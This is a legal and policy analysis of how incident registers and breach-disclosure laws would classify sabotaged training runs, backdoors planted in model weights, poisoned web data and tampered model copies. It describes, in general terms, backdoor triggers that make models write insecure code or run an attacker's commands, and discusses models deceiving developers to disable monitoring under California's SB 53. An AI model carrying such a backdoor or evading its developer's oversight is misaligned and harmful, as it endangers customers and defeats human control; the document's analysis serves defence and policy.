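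The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, or CVE, gives individual flaws in products unique numbers so that people can refer to them unambiguously. A flaw qualifies if someone could exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition doesn't exclude AI products, and the programme has numbered many flaws in the software around models, such as libraries loading model files unsafely.

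It is less clear whether a backdoor in a model's weights counts as a flaw in this sense when the model's software works properly. The best precedent is the backdoor that a trusted maintainer planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and that a developer discovered in 2024. It received a CVE number even though it was deliberate. A backdoor planted in a released model is closely similar, and there is a good case for giving it a number too. But a CVE record normally lists the affected versions and how to fix them, and the developer of a backdoored model may have no clean version to offer.

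The AI Incident Database was inspired by CVE, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). But a flaw that harms a thousand customers gets only one CVE number, while the database might record it as many incidents.

### The test cases compared

The table applies each scheme to the four cases as described in the first section, before anyone has used the backdoor or been harmed by the tampered copy. The last row uses the general definitions of a security incident in NIST's glossary.

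| Scheme | What it counts | Wasted run | Planted backdoor | Poisoned web data | Tampered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Harms and plausible harms | Disputed | Hazard | Hazard if the model could plausibly learn something harmful | Hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms, with issues kept separately | Probably outside scope | Issue | Issue at most | Issue |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques | No close match | Poison Training Data | Poison Training Data | Manipulate AI Model |
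| NIST attack taxonomy | Types of attack | Availability attack, using control of source code | Backdoor poisoning | Backdoor poisoning | Model poisoning |
| OWASP | Categories of risk | Not covered | Data and Model Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning, or Supply Chain |
| CVE | Flaws in products | No, since there is no product | Arguably, once someone finds it | Not the pages, but arguably the resulting model | Probably not, since the original has no flaw |
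| Security incident | Events that compromise systems or information | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Not at the original developer |

The technique catalogues classify poisoning well, whoever does it. They are harder to apply when an insider deliberately wastes a training run, because the insider changes neither the data nor a finished model. An ordinary security team would find this one of the easiest cases to classify, and would label it an insider attack and open an incident file.

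### Lost computing time as harm to property

A company that discards a training run after weeks of computing has lost money, and in the OECD's notes Perset and Aranda include financial harm to organisations under harm to property. They set no minimum amount, though a *serious* incident requires serious harm.

It is harder to say whether the AI system's development "leads to" the loss. One could argue that it does, because training is part of development and the training run consumed the money. One could also argue that the saboteur caused the loss and the AI system was merely what he damaged. Perset and Aranda's copyright example doesn't resolve this, because it involves training that harms someone outside the company, not sabotage of the training itself.

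The OECD's incident monitor seems to take the broader view. Its entry on the Beijing deletion cites an AI system "whose data and computational resources were deliberately destroyed" as the reason the deletion is an AI incident. This describes harm *to* an AI system, but not how the system's development, use or malfunction led to the harm.

The narrower view, that wasted computing alone does not make an AI incident, is more workable. The OECD's definition does not mention intent, so if wasted computing were enough, a run that failed because of a faulty chip or a programmer's typo would also count. Developers would then either report large numbers of routine breakdowns or ignore the definition. A reporting scheme could avoid this by explicitly requiring that the interference be deliberate.

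The AI Incident Database's rules more clearly exclude a wasted training run. Atherton and McGregor accept financial loss as harm, but the run fails their causation test because the half-trained model didn't cause the loss. The best counterargument is that their rule on outages lets an editor record an AI service's failure if it causes material financial loss, and a ruined run also leaves a company without a system it was counting on. But an outage harms people because a working AI system has stopped doing its job, and the model in a wasted run was never put into use.

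### A backdoor nobody has used

The planted backdoor fits the OECD's definition of a hazard well. It is a circumstance that arose in training, and insecure code could plausibly lead to financial harm. The definition requires harm to be plausible rather than likely, so the backdoor qualifies even though only the insider knows the trigger and the harm may never come. An insider who plants a backdoor also presumably intends to use it.

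Whether a backdoor is a hazard depends more on what it does than on whether anyone has triggered it. The model from Souly and colleagues' experiments that switches to German has a backdoor but would hardly be a hazard in most uses. ATLAS and NIST would classify it the same way as the insecure-code backdoor because the method is the same. A hazard report therefore needs to describe the backdoor's behaviour, which a technique label doesn't do.

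The two harm-based schemes treat undetected harm differently, which could matter here. If a customer has unknowingly triggered the backdoor and attackers have exploited the resulting code without anyone noticing, the OECD's definition already makes this an incident, while under Atherton and McGregor's definitions it remains an issue until someone detects the harm. In practice the OECD couldn't record an unknown event either, but a company deciding later when the incident began would get a different date from each scheme.

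Poisoned web pages are harder to classify because more steps separate them from harm. A page that no crawler has collected is not yet part of any system's development. Once a developer trains on it, the OECD's wording on training applies, but the event is a hazard only if it could plausibly lead to harm. Harm becomes much less plausible if the developer tests the trigger visible on the page and the model does not respond to it.

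Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors can record an attempted exploit as near harm when a real target was in credible danger and a failed step or an outside intervention prevented the outcome, but they should not include every blocked probe. A few hundred bad pages that a filter removed are closer to a blocked probe. The tampered copy is easier to classify because someone deliberately made a working model dangerous and put it where others will find it.

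The database's form also fits the tampered copy better than the sabotaged training run. Editors can list the person who republishes the weights as a "developer", meaning someone who materially produced the technology. The form has no obvious field for a company insider who spoils a training run, because he isn't the organisation that built the system and he hasn't deployed it. The guide does let editors list an attacker as a deployer when the attacker uses the system.

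### The ByteDance case in the databases

The ByteDance story broke in October 2024. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2024) lists all 49 incidents that the AI Incident Database added that October and November (numbers 807 to 855), and the ByteDance case isn't among them.

A lack of attention to China doesn't explain the ByteDance case's absence well, because the same list includes a collision involving a Baidu robotaxi in Wuhan and three entries about Chinese scams or fabricated disaster reports, and English-language outlets covered the intern's dismissal widely. But the editors were still working through a backlog, much of which they had dealt with by about November 2024, as Atherton (2025) writes in *AI Incident Roundup*. They also add old events, including a 2019 wrongful arrest in the October and November list, so the ByteDance case could have been added later.

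Under the current rules, an editor would have good reason to reject it on the causation test, because even in the account of the intern's former colleagues, the models didn't cause the harm. The dispute about what the intern did wouldn't rule it out, since the database records allegations.

It is less clear whether the OECD's monitor recorded the case. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on news articles from outside outlets. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, a few weeks after the story broke. If the OECD applied the reasoning it used for the 89-terabyte deletion, it would label ByteDance's losses an AI incident.

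TechNode (2024) reported the event as a security lapse that showed weaknesses in how ByteDance managed its technical training. From what is publicly known, "security lapse" seems a better description than "AI incident", because the intern had legitimate access to shared machines and misused it, as a disgruntled employee might in any software company.

### One label or two

People who design reporting schemes could keep poisoning and sabotage in security reporting, treat them as AI incidents, or record them in both systems under a shared identifier. Few have argued for any of these options with training sabotage in mind, so their positions have to be inferred from schemes built for other purposes.

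Wei and Heim come closest to treating poisoning and sabotage purely as security matters, and their study excludes systems that outsiders have compromised. Atherton and McGregor reach a similar conclusion about sabotage that wastes a training run, but not about backdoors.

This approach makes practical sense because security teams hold the login records, know how to investigate an insider and are used to keeping details confidential while an attacker might still exploit them. Keeping one register also means each event is counted once. But a company usually closes a security file when it has removed the intruder and repaired its systems. The file may record that an employee altered a dataset but not what the model learned from it, which customers need to know. The approach also misses poisoned web pages and tampered copies, which involve no break-in.

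The OECD's definitions support treating poisoning and sabotage as AI incidents or hazards. The argument is that the damage lies in the model's behaviour, which may harm people unconnected to the company where the tampering took place. A hazard category can include poisoned pages and tampered copies before anyone gets hurt.

This approach has its own gaps. An AI incident register would omit the wasted run under the stricter causation test. Under the broader reading, it would include the run, but also many ordinary crashes unless someone narrowed the wording. The approach also wouldn't prevent double counting, because a company that discovers an insider attack would still have to treat it as a security incident. Monitors that rely on news reports can record only incidents that become public.

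Dixon and Frase (2025) come closest to proposing both in *AI Incidents*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They want a federated system in which mandatory, voluntary and public reports use a standard set of information. Giving incidents an identifier shared with security registers would extend that idea.

A shared identifier would reduce double counting only if it were assigned to the right thing. Suppose an insider plants one backdoor in a model, and attackers later use it against 200 customers. This involves one security incident at the developer, one altered model, and possibly 200 AI incidents, plus further security incidents at the customers' companies. An identifier for the insider's attack wouldn't help a customer who knows only which model they run, while a separate identifier for each harm would make it hard to see that the harms had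 a common cause.

The number should therefore identify the altered version of the model. Reports of break-ins and harms could then cite the same number, and researchers could count altered models to study attacks on training or count harms to study consequences. CVE already works much like this for software. It also lets organisations reserve a number before publishing the details, which would help when describing a backdoor might reveal its trigger.

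The arrangement would suit planted backdoors and tampered copies well, but it isn't necessary for wasted runs. Nobody will use the spoiled model, so a security report can include everything of interest, including the altered code that other developers might want to look for.

An identifier linking two records would do little for poisoned web data that had no detectable effect, because there may be no records to link. A developer who finds 250 suspicious pages may have neither a break-in to report to a security register nor a harm to report to an AI register. Even if the pages did not affect this developer's model, they might affect another company's. Recording them would require a register that accepts reports of suspicious material without proof that it has changed a model.

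## Cybersecurity breach disclosure rules

Many companies that train AI models already have to report cybersecurity breaches, under laws that weren't written with training in mind. These laws cover insider tampering fairly well if the damage is large enough, but they cover poisoned web pages badly, because the developer's own crawler collects the pages and no one breaks into its systems.

Five laws matter most. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to tell investors about serious incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require reports to CISA, the cybersecurity agency, once a final rule takes effect. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, and the NIS2 directive covers the security of important services. China's national measures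 on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025.

| Law | Who must report | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | Listed companies | When the company finds the incident material | Four business days | The public |
| CIRCIA, not yet in effect | Covered companies in critical sectors | When the company reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | CISA, in confidence |
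| GDPR | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | When the organisation becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large companies in listed sectors | When the company becomes aware of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that | A national authority or response team, and sometimes customers |
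| China's measures | Network operators | When the operator discovers the incident | Four hours for most, one hour for critical infrastructure | The provincial cyberspace office, or the sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure |

### Listed companies in the United States

The SEC adopted its rule in July 2023. The rule has applied to most listed companies since 18 December 2023 and to smaller ones since 15 June 2024, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity* (2023). Companies report under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for news that investors need quickly. Foreign companies listed in the US make similar disclosures on Form 6-K, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). A privately owned AI developer generally has no duty under this rule, even if its models are sabotaged.

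The SEC's adopting release defines a cybersecurity incident as "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences" on or through a company's information systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or the information in them. Training data, training code and model weights are all information in a company's systems, so tampering with them fits easily under "integrity". An insider's interference with training over months can count as one incident, even if each change was minor.

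The definition also covers systems the company uses but does not own. Many developers train on rented processors, and sabotage there counts just as it would on their own. The SEC kept this wording against the advice of many companies because a firm could otherwise avoid the rule by contracting out all its computing.

### What counts as unauthorised

A company that did not want to report could argue that nothing unauthorised had happened, since its engineers are allowed to edit the training code. It might point to *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Supreme Court held in that case that a police sergeant who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorised access under the main computer-crime statute, because he was entitled to use the database.

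This argument is weak under the SEC's rule. The word "unauthorized" describes the occurrence, not the person's access, and an employer that lets an engineer edit code has not authorized the engineer to ruin a training run. The SEC also says that accidents are generally unauthorized occurrences, and gives the example of a company that exposes customer data by mistake. Deliberate sabotage by an employee can surely be an incident if an accident can.

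Poisoned web data is much harder to fit under the definition, because the company approved every step on its systems, from collecting the pages to training on them. If an unwanted result were enough to make an event unauthorised, the rule would cover every model trained on the open web.

The best counterargument is that pages written to plant a trigger in a model are like an email with a malicious attachment. The sender has the right to send an email, the company's server accepts it, and an employee chooses to open it. Security teams still call the result an incident because the attachment then does something on the company's machines that the company never agreed to. The pages do something similar to the model's weights.

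Poisoning a model's training data more closely resembles a cybersecurity breach once the model has learned the trigger. Until then, the poisoned pages are unwanted text in a very large dataset, like a malicious email attachment nobody has opened. A developer who finds the pages, tests the trigger and gets no response has a good case for calling the incident a blocked attempt. If the model does respond, the product is corrupted and the case for not disclosing is much weaker, although the SEC has not said which reading it would accept.

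Whether poisoning counts as a reportable breach can also depend on how the attacker delivers it. An attacker who buys an expired domain and posts poisoned text there has not broken into anyone's system. Hacking a working website to post the same text causes an incident at that website, but the site's owner would have no reason to think of AI developers when reporting it.

Tampering with a copy of a model leaves the developer's own systems and weights untouched, so the developer has no incident to disclose, even if its reputation suffers. A listed company that downloads and runs the copy may have one, because the altered model is on its systems.

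### Whether investors would care

A listed company has to disclose an incident only if it is material. The SEC uses the ordinary test from securities law, under which information is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider ..." when deciding whether to invest, or if it would significantly change the "total mix" of what investors know.

Some companies wanted a numerical threshold for disclosure, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because an incident can matter even if the financial loss falls below a threshold. A company must also weigh damage to its reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations.

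Suppose an insider sabotages a training run at a listed AI company with annual revenue of $20 billion and an operating profit of $4 billion. The company loses $50 million in computing and staff time. It catches the sabotage, releases nothing from the run and dismisses the insider.

The loss is 0.25 percent of revenue, less than a day's sales, and 1.25 percent of operating profit. Unless there are other aggravating factors, the company's lawyers would probably conclude that the incident is immaterial, and investors would never hear about it.

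A delay to an important product might change that. If the company expected the new model to bring in $500 million a quarter and has to release it three months late, it has postponed revenue equal to 2.5 percent of its annual total. That still might not be material for a fast-growing company, but it could be if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime and signs customers to long contracts.

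Now suppose the same company suspects a backdoor in its main product, which brings in $12 billion a year. It has found that an insider added strange examples to the fine-tuning data. It doesn't yet know whether the released model learned anything from them, but puts the chance at 20 percent. If the backdoor is real, the company expects customers who provide a quarter of the product's revenue to leave for a year.

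The possible loss is $3 billion, or 15 percent of the company's revenue. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the Supreme Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. At a 20 percent chance of a working backdoor, the expected loss is $600 million, twelve times the cost of the wasted run. At a 1 in 60 chance, it would still be about $50 million, equal to the cost of the run.

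The backdoor is probably material and the wasted training run probably isn't, even though nobody has yet lost anything because of the backdoor. The comparison is rough because it sets lost revenue against money already spent, and courts don't decide materiality by multiplication.

The company's evidence matters as well as its estimate. It knows that an insider altered its data, so an incident took place and only the consequences are uncertain. If it had only a few odd answers from the model, it might not yet know whether anyone had tampered with the training. In that case, it could tell investors voluntarily under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K or keep investigating.

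### Four days from a decision

Companies have four business days to file after they decide that an incident is material. If the company finds the altered data on Monday 2 March 2026 and decides on Friday 13 March that the incident is material, it must file by Thursday 19 March. Companies and journalists often get this deadline wrong. JD Supra, for example, wrote that companies have four business days from discovery.

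This could tempt a company to put off deciding. The SEC therefore requires the decision "without unreasonable delay" and gives examples of what would break the rule, such as postponing a committee meeting or changing internal procedures to allow more time. It also says a company may know enough to decide before its investigation is finished, especially if the incident affects its "crown jewels". The weights of an AI developer's main model would probably qualify.

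Deciding whether to disclose a backdoor is unusually slow. Investigators can check which files an intruder copied in an ordinary break-in, but after a change to training data they may have to test the model for a behaviour they can't describe. The SEC's examples suggest that a company can't wait to finish testing before it decides if it already knows that someone deliberately altered its main product.

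The US Attorney General can delay disclosure that would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. The delay can last up to 30 days, with an extension of up to 30 more and, in extraordinary national security cases, up to another 60. A backdoor in a model that hospitals or government agencies use might qualify for a delay.

The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and effect on the company. It need not include technical details that would hinder the response, so a company can leave out the trigger. Such a filing, like ByteDance's public statement, would do little to help other developers look for the same attack. But the SEC allows a company to warn similar companies and the government as soon as it discovers an incident, before deciding whether the incident is material.

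No Item 1.05 filing about a sabotaged or poisoned model seems to have attracted public notice. The closest well-known filing predates the rule and came from the software company SolarWinds. In December 2020 it reported that attackers had inserted a vulnerability into Orion, a product that accounted for about 45 percent of its revenue. It believed that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the affected versions. The attackers had tampered with the process that produced the software, so customers received the malicious code as an official update. A backdoor planted in a model would reach customers in much the same way.

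### The argument over potential harm

Most of the lawyers and trade groups who commented on the SEC's definition wanted it narrower. They objected to "jeopardizes" because it covers incidents that only might cause harm. Some suggested "adversely affects" or "results in substantial loss of" instead. They worried that companies would have to examine, and perhaps disclose, many events that caused no harm.

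The SEC replied that the materiality test already excludes trivial incidents. It added that harm can be real but delayed, as when a thief takes a company's designs and sells them over the following years. It kept the word "jeopardizes" so that companies would consider harm they can foresee. The SEC was thinking of stolen secrets, but its reasoning also fits a dormant backdoor well.

The dispute continued on 10 April 2026, when five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow Item 1.05 (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). They argue that the rule leads to premature disclosures that are less useful to investors. According to the legal blog freewritings.law, their second choice is for the SEC to copy a rule for banks that covers only incidents causing "actual harm" and material disruption.

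The words "actual harm" alone might not exclude a planted backdoor. The insider has corrupted the data and the weights, so a lawyer could argue that their integrity has already been harmed. The second condition would exclude the backdoor, because it disrupts nothing until someone uses the trigger.

The worry about disclosing too early is better founded. Some commenters told the SEC that public notice of a weakness attracts other attackers. That risk is greater for a backdoored model than for most software, because the developer may need weeks to retrain it. Still, a filing that leaves out the trigger does little to help attackers exploit the backdoor, and investors would want to know that a company's main product may be corrupted. The SEC's broader wording seems right for training sabotage.

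Item 1.05 was still in force in September 2026, when Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* listed it among companies' current duties. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes the SEC's more general review of its disclosure rules as continuing in November.

### Critical infrastructure in the United States

CIRCIA would cover many companies without listed shares. Congress passed it in 2022 and CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, but companies still do not have to report under it. CISA missed its September 2026 target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

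The proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) attributes the 316,000 figure to CISA. A large AI developer would very likely be covered because of its size. The proposal would also cover smaller companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government.

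These details could change. CISA held public meetings in June 2026 to hear more from industry, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie think the meetings may indicate how the final rule will differ (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

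Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, an incident is something that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or the information on it. To be reportable, the incident must also be substantial, which could mean a substantial loss of integrity, a serious effect on safety, a significant disruption of operations or a significant compromise through a third party. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes these tests, sometimes as if they were already final.

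The phrase "without lawful authority" creates the same problem with insiders as "unauthorized", and probably has the same answer. An engineer may have authority to change the code but not to endanger the system. The word "actually" is a more serious obstacle for poisoned web pages, because a developer who has only found suspicious text can't show that it endangered anything.

A planted backdoor in a widely used model would probably count as a substantial loss of integrity, although CISA has not said so. The wasted run is a less certain case, because CIRCIA is meant to protect critical services. The sabotage disrupts work inside the company, but the public can still use every product it could use before.

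CISA would receive the report in confidence. National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Sheriffs Continue to Multiply and Crack Down* contrasts this with the SEC's public filings, which may lead to shareholder lawsuits. A company that suspects a backdoor might therefore speak more freely to CISA than to investors. It can already report to CISA voluntarily. CISA's updated form, released on 9 November, includes a question about insider threats.

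### Personal data and essential services in Europe

Under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. Altering or deleting personal data can therefore be a breach even if none is disclosed, whether the attacker is an insider or an outside hacker.

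Sabotage of a model often does not affect personal data. In the wasted run, the insider changes code, and in the planted backdoor, he adds invented programming examples, so neither alters anyone's personal information. An insider who deleted a training set, as the engineer in Beijing did, might cause a personal data breach if it contained information about people. Even then, the company need not notify the authority if the deletion is unlikely to put those people's rights and freedoms at risk. Losing one company's copy of public web pages would seldom create such a risk.

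If a model's weights contain personal data, an insider who trains the model to make false accusations against a named person has arguably altered that data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in December 2024 that whether a model is anonymous must be decided case by case.

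Another reason poisoned web data mostly falls outside the GDPR is that a personal data breach must involve a breach of security, and it is hard to say whose security failed when a crawler copied a public page. If the poison later makes the model reveal its users' private conversations, that disclosure would very likely be a personal data breach.

The 72-hour period starts at awareness, which the Board's guidance describes as a reasonable degree of certainty that personal data has been compromised. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the period to 96 hours and requiring notice only when the risk is high, which could make reports of tampering slower and rarer.

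NIS2 fits damaged models better. It defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The definition does not mention authorisation, so nobody has to show that an engineer exceeded his permissions or that an outsider broke in. The incident must be significant, but it qualifies if it *could* cause severe disruption, financial loss, or considerable damage to other people.

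NIS2's coverage is its weak point, because developing AI models is not among the sectors it lists. A company that sells access to its models over the internet may count as a cloud computing provider, since the directive's explanatory text includes software offered as a service. A developer that only publishes weights for others to download would be much harder to include. The exact duties also depend on the country, because member states had to put the directive into national law by 17 October 2024 and many were late.

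Under an EU regulation from October 2024, an incident at a cloud provider or one of several other types of digital business is significant if it causes a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The $50 million training run in the earlier example is far above this threshold, so the company could have to report its loss to a European authority within a day even if the loss is too small to disclose to American investors. The company might argue that a failed training run affects its research and not the service it provides. This defence has some force, because the general duty refers to effects on services.

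Under another test in the 2024 regulation, a cloud provider's incident is significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the integrity of data related to the service, with no minimum loss required. A planted backdoor fits this test very well because the weights of a hosted model are clearly related to the service. The test might also cover poisoned web data, provided the developer has evidence that the model learned the trigger and that someone planted it on purpose.

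### China's four-hour deadline

China's measures were not yet in force when the ByteDance and 89-terabyte cases took place in 2024. They apply to network operators in China, which include network owners, network managers and companies that provide services over networks. ByteDance and most other Chinese AI developers would qualify.

An incident can result from human actions, attacks, vulnerabilities, faulty hardware or software, or natural disasters. It must harm a network, an information system, or the data or applications in it, and have a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. This definition covers insiders regardless of what their accounts allowed them to do.

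Operators must report incidents that reach the second-lowest of four grades, for example by causing a direct economic loss of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The 89-terabyte deletion cost about 204,000 yuan, so the employer would not have had to report it on this basis. ByteDance's claimed loss of 8 million yuan would have met the threshold if it was direct, but the court rejected the claim.

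The short deadline assumes that an operator can quickly tell how bad an incident is, as it can when a server fails. In the wasted run, engineers might need days to determine whether sabotage or a bug spoiled the model, and longer to work out how much computing was lost. The measures let an operator report what it knows first and add details later, but they require a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

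A planted backdoor causes no obvious loss until someone uses it or the company pays to retrain the model. The grading guide has a general category for other serious threats to national security, public order or the economy, which officials could apply to a backdoor in an important model. A developer with four hours to decide would have little guidance.

### How the test cases come out

The table describes the original developer's duties, assuming that each law covers the company and that the final CIRCIA rule resembles the proposal.

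| Law | Wasted run | Planted backdoor | Poisoned web data | Tampered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | An incident, but often immaterial | Probably reportable if the product is important | Disputed, and stronger if the model learned the trigger | No |
| CIRCIA proposal | Uncertain | Probably, if the model is widely used | Doubtful | No |
| GDPR | Usually no | Only if it affects personal data | Usually no | No |
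| NIS2 | Possibly, because of the financial loss | Probably, if the model is a hosted service | Possibly, if the model learned the trigger | No |
| China's measures | Yes, if the direct loss reaches 5 million yuan | Depends on the loss or the threat | Unlikely without a measurable loss | No |

These laws probably don't require a developer to tell anyone about poisoned pages it finds before training on them. That is reasonable from the point of view of the developer, its investors and its customers, since none of them has been harmed, but other developers have to rely on a voluntary warning.

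## State frontier AI laws in the United States

Breach disclosure laws apply to AI developers only because they are listed companies, run important systems or hold personal data. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for companies that train the largest models, and all three require them to report "critical safety incidents". California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

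The three laws define reportable incidents almost identically, and their definitions exclude most tampering with training. For example, if an insider plants a backdoor in a frontier model and the company finds it before anyone gets hurt, the company usually doesn't have to report it.

### What California counts as an incident

AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, has the full text of California's SB 53 in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Many known cases fall far below this threshold. If each GPU performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the 100 GPUs of ByteDance's LlamaGen project would need almost 80 years to reach it, and even the 8,000 GPUs in the ByteDance rumour would need about a year.

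A frontier developer must report four kinds of event, which can be given informal names:

- The weights clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modifying or stealing them, if death or bodily injury results.
- The catastrophe clause covers harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises.
- The loss-of-control clause covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
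- The deception clause covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

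### One injured patient or $900 million

The wasted run fails all four tests because nobody is hurt and the model never does anything. The company's loss wouldn't count even if it exceeded $1 billion, because the model did not cause it in any of the three listed ways.

The planted backdoor isn't reportable on the facts of the test case either. If attackers exploited the model's insecure code and stole $900 million from 200 customers, the company would still have no duty to report, because nobody was injured and the loss was below $1 billion. It probably would have no duty even if the loss were $1.1 billion, because people carried out the theft and the model only wrote the insecure code.

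But if the same code lets attackers shut down a hospital's computers and one patient is injured as a result, the weights clause could apply. Whether the company must report therefore depends more on which customers used the code than on how serious the tampering was.

With poisoned web data, it is hard to point to anyone who accessed or modified the weights without permission. The developer would not have to report finding the poisoned pages, but would have to report certain outcomes, such as the poisoned model later causing a catastrophe.

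The tampered copy seems to fit the weights clause better, because someone has directly altered a model's weights. But developers of open-weight models usually let people modify them, so the change may be authorised even if the misleading name isn't. Business groups asked lawmakers to exempt developers from responsibility for models that unrelated parties have substantially modified. The enacted law has no such exemption, so a developer could not be certain of avoiding the reporting duty if a tampered copy injured someone.

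### Can a backdoored model deceive its developer?

The deception clause requires no injury or damage, so it is the clause most likely to make a dormant backdoor reportable. The source of the deception also doesn't matter, so the clause could cover a model that an insider trained to switch off its developer's monitoring as well as one that learned to do so by itself.

The insecure-code backdoor is a poor fit. The insider has deceived the developer, but the model follows a rule it learned, and the bad code goes to customers. Treating the model's normal behavior in tests as a way of defeating the developer's monitoring would stretch the words "uses deceptive techniques", because the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent, whether or not anyone is testing it. The argument for including the backdoor would be stronger if the model were used to write the developer's own security software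 and the trigger made it leave a vulnerability there.

The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's commands, like the one in the pretraining experiment on agents, comes closer to meeting this requirement than one that produces insecure code, because the agent could carry out a cyberattack itself, without human supervision.

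Even then, the exception for tests could remove the duty to report. A developer that suspects a backdoor will probably test the model by entering the suspected trigger, which is arguably an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception makes sense for researchers who deliberately provoke models into deceiving them. But it also means a developer could confirm a planted backdoor in a test and still have no reportable incident, unless it had also caught the model deceiving it in ordinary use.

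### Is a half-trained model a frontier model?

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10²⁶ operations. It isn't clear whether this definition includes a model still in training.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, spread evenly over 100 days. The model passes the threshold of 10²⁶ operations on day 25. If the company discovers sabotage on day 20, after only 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, then on a literal reading there is no frontier model yet, but there would be one if the company discovered the same sabotage on day 40.

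The law's definition of a frontier developer, however, suggests that a model can count as a frontier model before its training passes the computing threshold. The definition includes someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. The words about intention would have no effect if a model counted only after passing it. But lawmakers left those words out of the definition of a frontier model, so they may have wanted to cover the company from the first day of training and the model only after it passes the threshold.

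The better reading seems to be that SB 53 covers unfinished models, particularly because courts must interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. But it still might not cover a training run that sabotage has ruined. A frontier model must also be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks", and a model that has failed to learn isn't adaptable to any. A court would have to decide whether to judge the model by what the company was trying to build or by what the sabotaged run produced.

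This makes little practical difference for most sabotage, because an unfinished model is unlikely to injure anyone. It matters more for the deception clause. If a model disables its developer's monitoring on day 20 of the example, the developer's duty to report could depend on how far training has progressed.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend any updates needed to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It must consider whether companies can work out if they are frontier developers before they start training. It isn't required to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

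### Changing weights without opening the file

An insider who plants a backdoor edits the training examples, and the company's own software then adjusts the weights. If the backdoor later injures someone, the company has to decide whether the insider made an unauthorised modification of the weights, which is unclear.

On a narrow reading, the insider's sabotage of the training run was not an unauthorised modification of the weights. Accessing, modifying and stealing weights all sound like things a person does to a stored file, and the insider never opened that file. The company had also authorised the training that changed the weights.

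On the broad reading, anyone who deliberately corrupts training modifies the resulting weights. SB 53 defines a model weight as a number that "is adjusted through training", so changing the training data is an obvious way to change the weights. An insider could produce much the same backdoor by editing either the data or the finished weights, so requiring a report about only one would be strange.

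The broad reading is more convincing for the planted backdoor, which the company plainly had not authorised the insider to add, and it also works for altered training code. It is weaker for poisoned web pages, which the company chose to collect. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding training data and code to the weights clause.

### A duty to protect the weights

The law is stricter about preventing tampering than about reporting it. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

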